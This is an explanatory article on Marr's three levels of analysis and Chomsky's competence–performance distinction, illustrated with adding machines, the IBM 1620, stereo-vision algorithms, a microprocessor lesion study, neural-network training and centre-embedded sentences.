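# Levels of Analysis and the Competence–Performance Distinction in Explaining Minds and Neural Networks

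## Background: functions, procedures and neural networks

Levels of analysis are different kinds of question about a system that processes information, such as a brain, an adding machine or a computer program. In the best-known scheme, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three questions: what the system does, what procedure it uses, and how that procedure is physically realised. The linguist Noam Chomsky's competence–performance distinction separates what a person knows or is able to do from what that person does on a given occasion, perhaps while tired or distracted. Both ideas began in the study of the human mind, and researchers now apply them to artificial neural networks, which their builders only partly understand.

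### Functions and algorithms

An input–output function pairs every permitted input with exactly one output. For example, addition of two-digit numbers pairs 47 and 38 with 85, and 60 and 12 with 72. The function does not specify how to calculate the sum. That requires an algorithm, which Dean (2016), in *Algorithms and the mathematical foundations of computer science*, describes as a procedure for achieving a mathematical end, typically computing a function's values. One of Dean's examples is the carrying method that children learn at school. Such a procedure has a finite description in terms of operations that a machine with finite resources can perform.

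Programmers meet the same contrast when they define a function. *The function concept*, a course note from Aalborg University, describes two ways to do so: list all the input-output pairs, or give an algorithm that finds the output for any input. Listing becomes impractical when there are many possible inputs. If the function is small enough, a machine can store the list and look up each output, which is itself a very simple algorithm.

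### Two ways to add

Two devices can add pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 in different ways. The first holds a table of 10,000 sums, one for each possible pair, and finds 47 + 38 by looking up that pair in a single step. The second holds only 100 entries, one for each pair of single digits. Each entry gives a digit and, if the sum is ten or more, a mark for a carry. To add 47 and 38, the second device looks up 7 + 8, gets 5 with a carry, and writes down the 5. It then looks up 4 + 3, gets 7, adds the carry and writes down 8.

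Both devices give 85, and they also agree on the other 9,999 sums. They are therefore input–output equivalent over two-digit addition, meaning they give the same output for every input considered, however they work inside. Someone who saw only two-digit questions and their answers could not tell the devices apart.

The IBM 1620, a scientific computer of the early 1960s, worked much like the carrying adder. It added by looking up digits in memory. In the machine's manual, IBM (1965) described an "Add table" of 100 memory positions, in which a flag on a digit marked a carry. The stored-sum design would not have fitted in the basic model, which could store 20,000 digits. The largest sum of two two-digit numbers, 198, has three digits, so 10,000 entries of that width take up 30,000 digits.

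The two devices also differ in how faults affect them. Suppose that a fault in the first device changes the entry for 47 + 38 from 85 to 86. One sum in 10,000 is now wrong, and the rest are unaffected. Now suppose that a fault in the carrying adder changes the entry for 7 + 8 from 15 to 16. The device makes an error whenever it adds 7 + 8, in that order, in the units or tens column, which affects 199 sums. For example, it gives 86 for 47 + 38 and 168 for 73 + 85. The pattern of errors is a clue to the procedure. IBM told programmers not to alter the table's positions because doing so could make the machine's arithmetic incorrect.

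The devices also differ on longer numbers. The first device needs a million entries to cover three-digit sums, and it can't answer 347 + 238 until somebody supplies them. The carrying adder needs no new entries, because it repeats the same steps in a third column, given somewhere to write the result. On the 1620, a number could have as many digits as the free memory could hold, but longer numbers took longer to add. By IBM's formula, a basic addition took 160 microseconds plus 80 for each digit of the field that received the sum, so 320 for a two-digit field and 400 for a three-digit one. A single look-up in a table of whole sums has no such step for each column, so timing them could help to tell the devices apart even where their answers agree.

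These two procedures plainly differ. It is less clear whether two carrying adders use the same algorithm if one adds the carry before it looks up the column and the other adds it afterwards. Dean argues that computer science has no settled answer to such questions. The usual proposal is that two programs or machines express the same algorithm when they are equivalent in some suitable sense, for example when each can simulate the other. But the field's practice leaves largely open which sense of equivalence is right. Talk of "the algorithm" that a system uses is therefore somewhat imprecise, even for systems far simpler than a neural network.

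### Neural networks and training

A programmer wrote the 1620's table. Nobody writes the corresponding part of a neural network. The network consists of many simple units, each with a number called its activation, and of connections between units, each with a number called its weight. Weights can be positive or negative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the basic arithmetic. The influence of unit *i* on unit *u* is

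influence = *a*ᵢ × *w*ᵢᵤ

where *a*ᵢ is the activation of *i* and *w*ᵢᵤ is the weight on the connection from *i* to *u*. Each unit adds up the influences on it and turns the total into its own activation by a fixed rule. With a simple threshold at 0.65, for instance, a total of 0.7 gives an activation of 1, and a total of 0.2 gives 0.

Units are usually arranged in layers. An input layer encodes the question, an output layer encodes the answer, and hidden layers lie between them. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network without hidden layers cannot compute even a function as simple as "one or the other, but not both". The number of weights grows quickly as units are added. Connecting each of a hundred input units to each of a hundred output units takes 10,000 weights.

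Training sets the weights. The network starts with random ones and receives an input for which the trainers know the right output. A learning rule then compares the network's output with the right one and shifts each weight a little, so as to shrink the error. For a network without hidden layers, one such rule is

change in *w*ᵢᵤ = learning rate × (desired activation of *u* − actual activation of *u*) × *a*ᵢ

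If the learning rate is 0.1, *i* has an activation of 1, and *u* has an activation of 0.4 when it should have 1, the weight goes up by 0.06. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation, a version for networks with hidden layers. It works backwards from the output to calculate how much each hidden unit contributed to the total error.

Training improves a quantity called the training objective. In the example, the objective measures how close the network's outputs are to the right ones, not how it computes them. A network with a perfect score on two-digit sums might therefore use something like the stored table, something like carrying, or a method unlike any taught in school. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, networks with many hidden units relative to the variety in their training examples tend to memorise particular cases and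 then do poorly on new ones.

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the steps. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and successive blocks of layers adjust that list using the surrounding text. The numbers for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, but if "baseball" appears earlier in the text, the layers can remove the animal meaning. The last layer assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

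The main training objective of a language model is to predict the next token accurately, over very large quantities of text. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses and on people's ratings of its outputs, and they often train it to produce intermediate "reasoning" tokens before it answers. Next-token prediction therefore fairly describes how a language model runs and how its training begins, but it leaves out the objectives that developers add later.

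### Why the weights are not enough

The people who build a neural network can read every weight and could, given enough time, work out any output by hand. Keller and Eisenmann add that engineers understand the hardware, that the software is a well-defined series of matrix multiplications, and that developers themselves specify the training objective. Yet language models have many capabilities that nobody predicted from this knowledge.

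Nothing in the weights shows which numbers do what. In the 1620 one can point to the memory position that holds 7 + 8, but a hidden unit in a trained network often has no single job like that and helps process many different inputs in different ways. Individual weights are also not always the right thing to look at. In the 1990s Jeffrey Elman trained networks to predict the next word of a sentence, and their patterns of hidden activation for nouns such as "boy" and "cat" were closer to each other than to the patterns for verbs such as "ran" or "ate". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, networks that start from different random weights often become equally good at a task and sort their inputs in similar ways, even when their individual weights are very different. Comparing two such networks weight by weight would miss what they have in common.

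Physicists encounter this problem in other systems. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water: "all you would have would be a mountain of computer tape". Information about the water's turbulence and temperature would be on the tape, but one would need those concepts to find it.

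People often call such a system a black box, meaning that an observer knows its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. Humphreys, a philosopher writing about scientific simulations, gave a more exact definition. He calls a process opaque to an agent at a given moment if and only if the agent is then ignorant of at least one of its "epistemically relevant elements". These are, roughly, the elements one must know to justify or explain the result, and they vary with the case. For example, a step in a proof may be essential for one reader and too trivial to count for another.

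On this account, a system is a black box only to a particular person at a particular time. The 1620's arithmetic was opaque to a user who had never opened the manual, and much less opaque to the same user after reading it. Having a network's weights does not make the network transparent if the relevant elements lie elsewhere. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) applies Humphreys's account to machine learning and observes that developers usually have the weights and are often the first to ask for further explanation.

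In Humphreys's stronger notion, a process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. Whether a large network is opaque to people in this sense depends on what the relevant elements are. No one could check billions of multiplications one by one, but if the relevant elements are fewer and larger, such as a carry, a person might be able to know them all. A review of Humphreys's earlier book *Extending Ourselves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions two sources of opacity. A computation may run too fast for anyone to follow, or there may be no explicit algorithm that links inputs to outputs. Slowing a neural network down would remove only the first source.

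Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limits of the observer. This claim is about the source of opacity, so one can accept it and still use Humphreys's definition to say who lacks which piece of knowledge.

Researchers have two basic tools, probing and intervention, for learning what they cannot easily see from the weights. Probing reads information off a network's activations, usually by training a simple classifier to predict some property of the input from them. Intervention means deliberately changing part of the network to see what difference that part makes. Keller and Eisenmann report a probe on Llama-3-8B, a small language model, that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy using the activations of a single middle layer. The result shows that those activations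 contain information about truth. To find out whether the later layers use it, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output, just as changing the entry for 7 + 8 shows which sums depend on it.

The same network may thus be described by a complete list of its weights, by a procedure with recognisable steps, and by the function it computes. What kinds of description can a system have, and which of them explains it?

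## Marr's three levels of analysis

David Marr studied vision at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1970s. His book *Vision* came out in 1982, two years after he died. In its first chapter, *The Philosophy and the Approach*, he argued that people must be able to answer three kinds of question about an information-processing machine to understand it completely. He used a supermarket cash register as an example.

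| Level | Question | Answer for the cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why does that suit its task? | Addition, because it fits the rules of shopping |
| Algorithmic | How does the system represent its inputs and outputs, and what procedure leads from one to the other? | Arabic numerals, added from the right with carrying |
| Implementational | What physical parts realise the representation and the procedure? | Notched wheels, or electronic circuits |

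### The cash register

The computational level has two parts. One is what the register computes: addition, which is the same function whether someone writes the numbers in Arabic, Roman or binary numerals. The other is why it computes that and not, say, multiplication. Marr's answer comes from the shop, not from the machine. He listed four rules that shoppers take for granted:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with something costs the same as the something alone (*a* + 0 = *a*).
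- The order in which the goods reach the cashier does not affect the total (*a* + *b* = *b* + *a*).
- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately does not affect the total ((*a* + *b*) + *c* = *a* + (*b* + *c*)).
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall (*a* + (−*a*) = 0).

Multiplication breaks the first rule. A £3 item bought together with nothing would cost 3 × 0, so the customer would get it free.

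Marr wrote that, by a mathematical theorem, these conditions define addition. That is slightly too strong, because other operations also meet them. For example, cubing both prices, adding the cubes and taking the cube root meets all four conditions, but gives a total of about £1.26 for two £1 items. A fifth rule, that adding a one-penny item always raises the bill by a penny, excludes this operation. If prices are in whole pence, an item at *n* pence must then raise the bill by as much as *n* one-penny items, so the operation must be addition. With this rule added, Marr's argument works. Facts about the task determine the function, and we can find those facts without examining the inside of the machine.

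At the algorithmic level, the first step is to choose a representation. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, XXXVII in Roman and 100101 in binary, and each system makes some facts easy to see and others hard. Powers of ten are easy to spot in Arabic numerals but not in binary, and the reverse is true of powers of two. The representation also limits the choice of procedure, since carrying works well with Arabic or binary numerals but badly with Roman ones. More than one procedure may still work with the same numerals. The table of stored sums and the carrying adder, for example, have the same computational theory and differ only at the algorithmic and implementation levels.

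At the implementational level, a register might hold each digit as the position of a ten-notch wheel or as a pattern of voltages. A child who adds from right to left on paper may be using the same algorithm as the register, with very different physical parts. Marr gave another example, a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to run the standard unbeatable procedure for noughts and crosses.

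Marr thought that the three levels constrain one another only loosely, so some phenomena need an explanation at just one or two of them. For example, the eye's physical mechanism mainly explains the afterimage that people see after looking at a light bulb. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Some network in the brain presumably has two stable states, but a full explanation would also include the fact that the drawing has two equally plausible three-dimensional interpretations.

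### One theory of stereo vision, two algorithms

A cash register is easy to analyze because people already know what it is for. Marr and the physicist Tomaso Poggio applied the scheme to a harder case, stereo vision. The two eyes see a scene from slightly different places, so an object's image falls at a slightly different position in each eye. This difference, called disparity, indicates how far away the object is. To measure it, the visual system has to match points in one eye's image to the corresponding points in the other's.

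In 1960 Bela Julesz found that people can do this with no other clue. He used a computer to make pairs of random dot patterns that were identical except that a central square was shifted slightly sideways in one. Either pattern alone looks like noise, but someone who views one with each eye sees a square floating in front of the background.

Matching the dots is difficult because they all look alike. If each eye sees four dots in a row, there are 16 possible pairings and only 4 are correct. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, used two facts about the physical world to rule out the other 12. A point on a surface has only one position at a time, so each item in an image should get at most one disparity (the uniqueness constraint). Matter forms cohesive objects whose surfaces are generally smooth compared with their distance from the viewer, so disparity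 should vary smoothly almost everywhere (the continuity constraint). Like the rules of shopping for the cash register, these constraints define the correct matching and explain why it is correct.

These constraints have exceptions, unlike the rules of shopping. Marr and Poggio gave the example of a goldfish in a bowl, where a single point in the image may receive light from both the fish and the glass. They therefore applied uniqueness to sharp changes in brightness, which usually belong to one surface or the other. *The Uniqueness Constraint Revisited*, a later discussion of stereo matching, traces the constraint to the assumption that surfaces are generally opaque.

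Their first algorithm turned the constraints into a network with one cell for every possible match, that is, for every combination of a position and a disparity. At the start, every cell that stands for a possible match is on, false matches included. Cells for neighbouring positions at the same disparity then excite each other, which favours continuity. Cells that lie along the same line of sight from either eye inhibit each other, which enforces uniqueness. All the cells update together, over and over, by the rule

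new state = σ(*E* − ε × *I* + initial state)

where *E* is the number of active cells that excite this one, *I* is the number that inhibit it, ε sets the strength of inhibition, and σ is, in the simplest version, a threshold that gives 1 for a high enough total and 0 otherwise. Suppose that ε is 2 and the threshold is 3. A cell with nine active supporters and two active rivals gets 9 − 4 + 1 = 6 and stays on. One with three supporters and four rivals gets 3 − 8 + 1 = −4 and switches off. Marr and Poggio ran the network on random-dot patterns like Julesz's, and it settled on the correct matches.

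Three years later, Marr and Poggio (1979), in *A computational theory of human stereo vision*, restated the two constraints in almost the same words and proposed a different algorithm. The algorithm first filters each image at several degrees of coarseness. The coarsest filters keep only large features, which are far enough apart that false matches are rare. These rough matches then turn the eyes inwards or outwards until the finer features also come within matching range. A memory buffer stores each depth as the system finds it, so the system never has to match the whole image at once.

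Experiments on human vision had counted against the first algorithm. Eye movements seem to matter for human stereo vision, but the algorithm could in principle work without them. It also didn't explain how some people can fuse two images when one is 15% larger than the other, or how people cope when one image is badly out of focus. One finding favoured the algorithm. A fused image tends to stay fused while an experimenter pulls its two halves apart, as one would expect of cells that support each other. Marr and Poggio replied that the memory buffer could produce the same effect.

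The same kind of evidence separates the two adding devices. Both stereo algorithms solve the problem, so evidence about which one the brain uses has to come from how they fail, and Marr observed that different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways". He concluded that the brain does not use the first algorithm and does use something roughly like the second. The negative conclusion is safer, because other coarse-to-fine procedures might fit the same findings. Neither conclusion changed the computational theory.

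### Why Marr started at the top

Marr came to this view partly through disappointment with his own early work. In 1969 he had proposed that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, is a memory for learned movements, in which each of 15 million large cells can learn more than 200 patterns. Even if the theory was right, he later wrote, it did not help anyone program a mechanical arm. He had the same complaint about the search for cells that respond to particular objects. Finding a cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother, for example, would show that the cell exists, but not why the brain has it or how to build one.

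Marr argued that the computations in perception depend more on the problem to be solved than on the hardware that solves it, so an algorithm is easier to understand if one knows what problem it solves. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Feathers and wing shapes make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. Likewise, the wiring of the retina can explain how its cells respond as they do, but explaining why many of them respond to small circular patches of light and dark requires the mathematics of filtering an image.

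*In Defense of the Approach*, a later chapter of *Vision* written as a conversation with a sceptic, adds a second analogy. The Fourier transform re-expresses a signal as a combination of waves of different frequencies, and the fast Fourier transform is an efficient algorithm for calculating it. Marr saw no point in trying to understand that algorithm through the transistors of the IBM 370 computer that runs it, because the task is too difficult. He had pointed out in an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), that a laser and photographic plates can carry out the same transform by a quite different, parallel method. Someone who knew the mathematics could recognise what the two machines have in common, which a list of the computer's transistors would not show.

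Both analogies show that studying the parts alone can't answer the "why" question. They are less useful as advice about where to begin, because everyone knew that birds fly before anyone studied feathers, whereas the task of a given brain area is often in dispute. Marr's sceptic also worries that researchers might work out an excellent theory of a task when neurons can only carry out a cruder one. Marr agreed that this had probably happened already. A computer can solve the equations that recover an object's shape from its shading, at least in simple cases, but people are poor at the task and may rely on simplistic assumptions. Marr still thought the better theory was useful background for finding the cruder one. His concession implies that the hardware can affect which function a system computes as well as how it computes it.

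How much priority Marr gave the top level is open to dispute. Poggio (1981), in *Marr's Approach to Vision*, wrote that Marr emphasised it because others had neglected it, not because it was the most important. Marr's 1976 working paper, however, calls it both the most neglected level and the most important. Marr also thought the neglect went beyond neuroscience, and complained that critics of Chomsky's grammar had mistaken a theory of what people compute for a theory of how they compute it.

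### A microprocessor as a test case

If Marr was right, even complete data about a system's parts should leave researchers puzzled unless they know what the parts are for. He remarked in *Vision* that someone who recorded from single elements of an ordinary computer would be unlikely to work out what those elements were doing. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502-family processor in the 1970s Atari games console.

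An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its 3,510 transistors and all their connections, and written a simulator that reproduces the state of every wire. Jonas and Kording therefore had data that no neuroscientist has for a brain. They used the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

One experiment copied lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong without it. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of these 385 are "Donkey Kong transistors",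 since the transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that particular games happen to need.

The other methods did little better. A few transistors switched at rates closely related to the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although none of the five examples had any direct role in setting it. An analysis of how regions of the chip influence one another found some real connections and missed others. A method that summarised the activity of all the transistors picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important, but finding them did not reveal how the chip processes information.

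Jonas and Kording contrast these results with what an engineering student learns. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers to an arithmetic unit or a store. The arithmetic unit contains an adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the analyses produced this account of what each part is for.

This result supports Marr on one point, since complete knowledge of the wiring, good enough for a perfect simulation, did not amount to an explanation. Lesions can still be informative when the test matches what the damaged part is for. A fault in one entry of the IBM 1620's addition table, for example, produces a revealing pattern of errors in addition. Starting a video game, however, draws on most of the chip at once, and the game's rules are in its program, not in the processor. Jonas and Kording similarly suggest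 that lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. They also suggest that someone who understood binary encoding might be able to look for an adder. They did not test this top-down approach, so their experiment does not show that it would have worked.

They warn against generalising too freely from chips to brains, which are noisy, far more parallel, and products of evolution instead of a small design team. But some of these differences make the chip easier to study than a brain. It has one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time, and the methods still fell short.

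### Kinds of question or layers of a machine?

The chip also raises a difficulty for Marr's scheme, because the engineer's account has many layers, from instructions down to transistors, and it isn't obvious which one is the algorithmic level. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, argues that Marr conflated two different ways of changing a description.

One is a change of grain, in which a description breaks a step into smaller steps. The other is a change of context, from describing what a part does within the whole to describing the part by itself. McClamrock's example is a valve in a carburettor, which is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Examining the valve alone wouldn't show which it is. Context can also change while grain stays the same. Assembly language translates the raw numbers of machine code one-for-one into readable labels. The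 units are no bigger, but the labels show whether a number is serving as an instruction or as data.

Moving from "the register adds up prices" to "the register carries digits" divides one sum into several column steps and also replaces talk of prices and numbers with talk of numerals and rules for handling them. Because either change can be made without the other, McClamrock thinks it a mistake to fix the number of levels at three. A computer may do accounts by running a program written in Lisp, which runs as machine code, which runs on logic gates. Each layer has its own procedure, and another program, rather than a physical part, may carry out a layer's basic steps. The number of such layers in a brain is an empirical question, and there could be none or many.

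His solution is to ask Marr's three questions at every layer: what procedure is at work there, what it contributes to the whole system, and what carries out its basic steps. In 1985, the psychologist Donald Broadbent regarded the neural network models of James McClelland and David Rumelhart as mere implementation, while they insisted that their models were algorithmic. If a system can have several algorithmic layers, both sides could have been right.

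Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that Marr's levels are different perspectives on the same mechanism, rather than levels of organisation, which relate wholes to their parts. If they are right, McClamrock's objection about counting applies only to a misreading of Marr, though a tempting one, since Marr described his bottom level as the physical device. In practice, their position is close to McClamrock's. On both views, the levels are kinds of question, and a system can have any number of layers of parts.

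### What the top level is about

Bechtel and Shagrir focus mainly on the computational level. They argue that many philosophers neglect Marr's "why", which connects the system with its environment. These philosophers take the level to state the function that a system computes, to describe an idealised competence, or simply to identify the phenomenon that the lower levels explain.

They illustrate this with the brain circuit that holds the eyes in position. The circuit receives signals that encode how fast the eye should move, and it produces signals that encode where the eye should be. To get from one to the other it computes an integral, adding up velocity over time:

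new position = old position + ∫ velocity d*t*

An eye that rotates at 20 degrees a second for half a second turns 10 degrees, whatever the brain does. The change in the eye's position is the integral of its velocity. The circuit's calculation has the same mathematical structure as this movement, which explains why integration is the right thing to compute, and why a circuit that factorised its inputs would not point the eyes in the right direction.

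The same relation helps researchers discover the function. Recordings showed velocity signals going in and position signals coming out, and theorists inferred that the system integrates from the known relation between velocity and position. Bechtel and Shagrir admit that Marr was too optimistic about this method, because the relevant facts about the environment are often far from obvious. Their reading fits the cash register and stereo vision examples well, since the rules of shopping and the smoothness of surfaces are facts about the world outside the system.

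Some recent uses of the scheme leave out this element. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, equates Marr's computational level with a system's goal and its mapping from inputs to outputs. It also divides his implementational level into three: the system's own causal structure, its functions as an organism, and its coupling with its environment. This puts the environment at the bottom of the scheme, whereas Bechtel and Shagrir would put it at the top. *Marr's three levels for embryonic development* (2025) stays closer to Marr's original scheme. It treats embryonic growth as information processing and uses optimisation principles to state the problem that development has to solve, with gene networks as the implementation. Marr had named a developing embryo among the systems that need explanation at several levels.

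### Adding levels: architecture, learning and evolution

Marr's scheme originally had four levels. In a 1976 working paper, he placed "mechanisms" (components such as adders, multipliers and memories) between algorithms and hardware. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio list the same four levels and call them "nearly independent". *Vision* omitted the mechanisms level, leaving three.

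Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, argues for restoring a level that Marr dropped, which he calls computational architecture. Silicon or neurons can run an algorithm only if they are organised into components that can store and transform the right kind of representation. To add by carrying, a machine needs a place for each digit, something that adds one column, and somewhere to keep the carry. The IBM 1620 used a table in its ordinary memory to add a column, but another machine could follow the same procedure with a dedicated circuit. Poggio told Piccinini that Marr had dropped this level partly for simplicity, and partly because a brain has only one implementation, which researchers have to study anyway to discover its architecture.

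Some philosophers hold that people think in an inner language of digital symbols, and that evidence from neuroscience concerns only how the brain implements it. Piccinini replies that the evidence bears on the brain's architecture, which limits the algorithms it can run. If brains have no components that can process digital symbols, they cannot run algorithms that need them. One can accept this reasoning without agreeing with him about what the evidence shows. It implies that the algorithmic level depends more on the lower levels than *Vision* suggests.

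Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, extended the scheme upward by putting learning above the computational level and evolution above learning. He argued that someone who knows how to make a machine learn to recognise objects can build one without knowing what algorithm it ends up using. Large neural networks have since become the clearest example of such machines, although Poggio expected deep learning to be "just a distraction" in the same note.

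He also printed two colleagues' objections. Keith Nishihara suggested that learning, like vision, is a process with its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, rather than a level above them. Joel Leibo doubted that anyone could completely describe a system "at the level of learning", as one can at each of Marr's levels, and asked whether evolution was anything more than a particular learning algorithm. These objections succeed if levels are kinds of question about what a system does. Poggio's question about where a procedure came from is still a good one, but it concerns a different process. For example, an account of how a child learned to add is not another description of how the child adds 47 and 38.

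### Neighbouring schemes

Several other schemes are similar enough to Marr's to be confused with it. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished semantic, symbolic and physical levels, which McClamrock matches, in order, with Marr's three. Pylyshyn's top level concerns what a system's states are about, such as numbers. Marr's top level also requires an argument that the function the system computes suits its task.

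Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed a "knowledge level" in 1982. A description at this level attributes goals and knowledge to an agent and predicts that it will choose actions it knows will further its goals. Like Marr's computational level, it leaves out representations and procedures. But it explains actions as rational choices, whereas Marr specifies a function and derives it from constraints. Marr's approach can therefore explain why a cash register adds without attributing goals to the machine.

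The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three "stances" for predicting what something will do. An observer can apply the laws of physics (the physical stance), assume that the thing will work as designed (the design stance), or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). A stance is justified by the predictions it yields, but an answer at one of Marr's levels can be wrong even when its predictions succeed. For example, someone might correctly predict a machine's sums while wrongly claiming that it carries digits, when it actually looks the sums up in a stored table.

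Finally, Marr's levels are not a scale of physical size. All three questions apply even to a one-bit adder, a tiny part of the Atari's processor. It computes the sum of two binary digits and a carry, using a particular arrangement of logic gates, which are made of transistors. The same questions apply to the whole processor and to the console that contains it.

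## Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker-hearer's knowledge of a language, from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". A similar distinction applies to arithmetic. A person who knows how to add may still get a long sum wrong, and the mistake is no reason to think they don't know the method.

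### The ideal speaker-listener

Ordinary talk is full of false starts, slips and changes of plan. Chomsky therefore took as his subject "an ideal speaker-listener, in a completely homogeneous speech-community", who knows the language perfectly and never runs out of memory, loses attention or makes a mistake. Performance would directly reflect competence only in such a person. In real speakers, competence is one of several factors behind what they say, so a linguist has to infer their knowledge of the language from their speech. Chomsky observed that a child learning the language has the same problem.

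He called a fully explicit description of this knowledge a generative grammar, meaning a system of rules that assigns a structure to each of infinitely many sentences. A grammar "generates" a sentence, in the logician's sense, if its rules assign the sentence a structure. Speakers need not follow the order of the rules when they talk, and they usually can't state the rules, so the knowledge is largely tacit. Chomsky complained that people kept mistaking a grammar for a model of a speaker or hearer.

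The distinction gives linguists two ways to judge a sentence. It is grammatical if the rules of the language assign it a structure, which is a matter of competence. It is acceptable if people find it natural and understand it at once, which is a matter of performance. Both come in degrees, and they do not always match. "I called up the man who wrote the book that you told me about" is easy to follow. Moving "up" to the end makes the sentence clumsy, although the rules of English give it an interpretation just as they do the original.

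### Sentences inside sentences

Chomsky's best-known evidence comes from centre-embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another. The second sentence below comes from *Sentence comprehension and memory for embedded structure* (Larkin and Burns, 1977), and the others are a shorter and a longer version of it.

- One embedding: The wall that the tapestry covered crumbled.
- Two embeddings: The wall that the tapestry that the curator viewed covered crumbled.
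- Three embeddings: The wall that the tapestry that the curator that the museum hired viewed covered crumbled.

Most people follow the one with a single embedding, struggle with two and give up at three. Warren and Gibson (2002) trace this finding back to work from the 1950s and 1960s. Yet a very small grammar covers all three sentences:

sentence = noun phrase + verb

noun phrase = "the" + noun

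noun phrase = "the" + noun + "that" + noun phrase + verb

The last rule puts a noun phrase inside another noun phrase, so it can apply to its own results, and it sets no limit on how many times. It turns "the curator" into "the tapestry that the curator viewed", and that into "the wall that the tapestry that the curator viewed covered".

Chomsky attributes the limit to memory. A listener who hears "the wall" has to remember it until its verb arrives. With two embeddings, the listener has to remember three nouns before the first verb arrives, then match them to their verbs in reverse order: the curator viewed, the tapestry covered, the wall crumbled. A third embedding adds a fourth noun to remember.

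One could instead write a grammar that stops at two embeddings. It would need three kinds of noun phrase: a plain one, one that may contain a plain one, and one that may contain the second. It would state the same pattern twice, once for each level, and would assign no structure to the sentence with three embeddings. This grammar matches the rough observation that people can't cope with three, but it explains less than the unlimited grammar with a memory limit, for several reasons.

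One is that the trouble does not begin at three. Larkin and Burns asked students to listen to embedded sentences and restate them as simple ones, which requires matching each noun with its verb. Other groups heard a list of either digits or the same nouns and verbs without the rest of the sentence, and had to pair the first item with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. Each group had 15 to 17 students. The table gives the average number of correct pairs.

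| Embeddings | Pairs to find | Sentences | Nouns and verbs | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.69 | 1.75 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 2.26 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.82 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.48 |

Random pairing gives one correct pair on average, regardless of sentence length, so the students did little better than chance on sentences with two embeddings. They also misinterpreted nearly 15% of the sentences with only one. A grammar that allows up to two embeddings treats one and two alike, so it cannot explain this difference without a memory limit. But a memory limit also explains the failure at three, so the grammar's own limit is unnecessary.

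The list results suggest that the limit is memory. No rule of English applies to a bare list of nouns and verbs, but students did about as badly with the lists as with the sentences, and the differences were not statistically significant at any length. At three and four embeddings both groups were close to guessing, so the comparison is most informative in the first two rows.

A memory limit also predicts which long sentences are easy. "The curator viewed the tapestry that covered the wall that crumbled" reports the same three events and also has two relative clauses, but each verb comes almost immediately after its noun. Chomsky cited a mathematical result that a device with a fixed amount of memory can handle any number of clauses added at the right or left edge of a sentence, but only a limited number nested in the middle. A ban on using the relative-clause rule more than twice would wrongly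 exclude easy long sentences and fail to exclude nested sentences that contain no relative clauses.

The remaining reason concerns what happens when people get help. Miller and Chomsky (1963) compared two imaginary devices in *Finitary Models of Language Users*. One stores the whole grammar but has little working memory, and the other is built to understand only the sentences the first can manage. They behave identically until they are given extra memory. The first then understands more sentences without further instruction, while the second has to be redesigned. The carrying adder and the table of stored sums differ in much the same way when the numbers get longer.

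Miller and Chomsky made the idea precise. For a certain class of grammars, they described a mechanical method that takes a grammar *G* and a number *m* and produces a finite device. The device can find the structure of any sentence that *G* generates with at most *m* levels of self-embedding, in which a phrase sits inside another of the same kind with words on both sides. For each sentence *G* generates, some *m* is large enough, and raising *m* adds working space without changing *G*.

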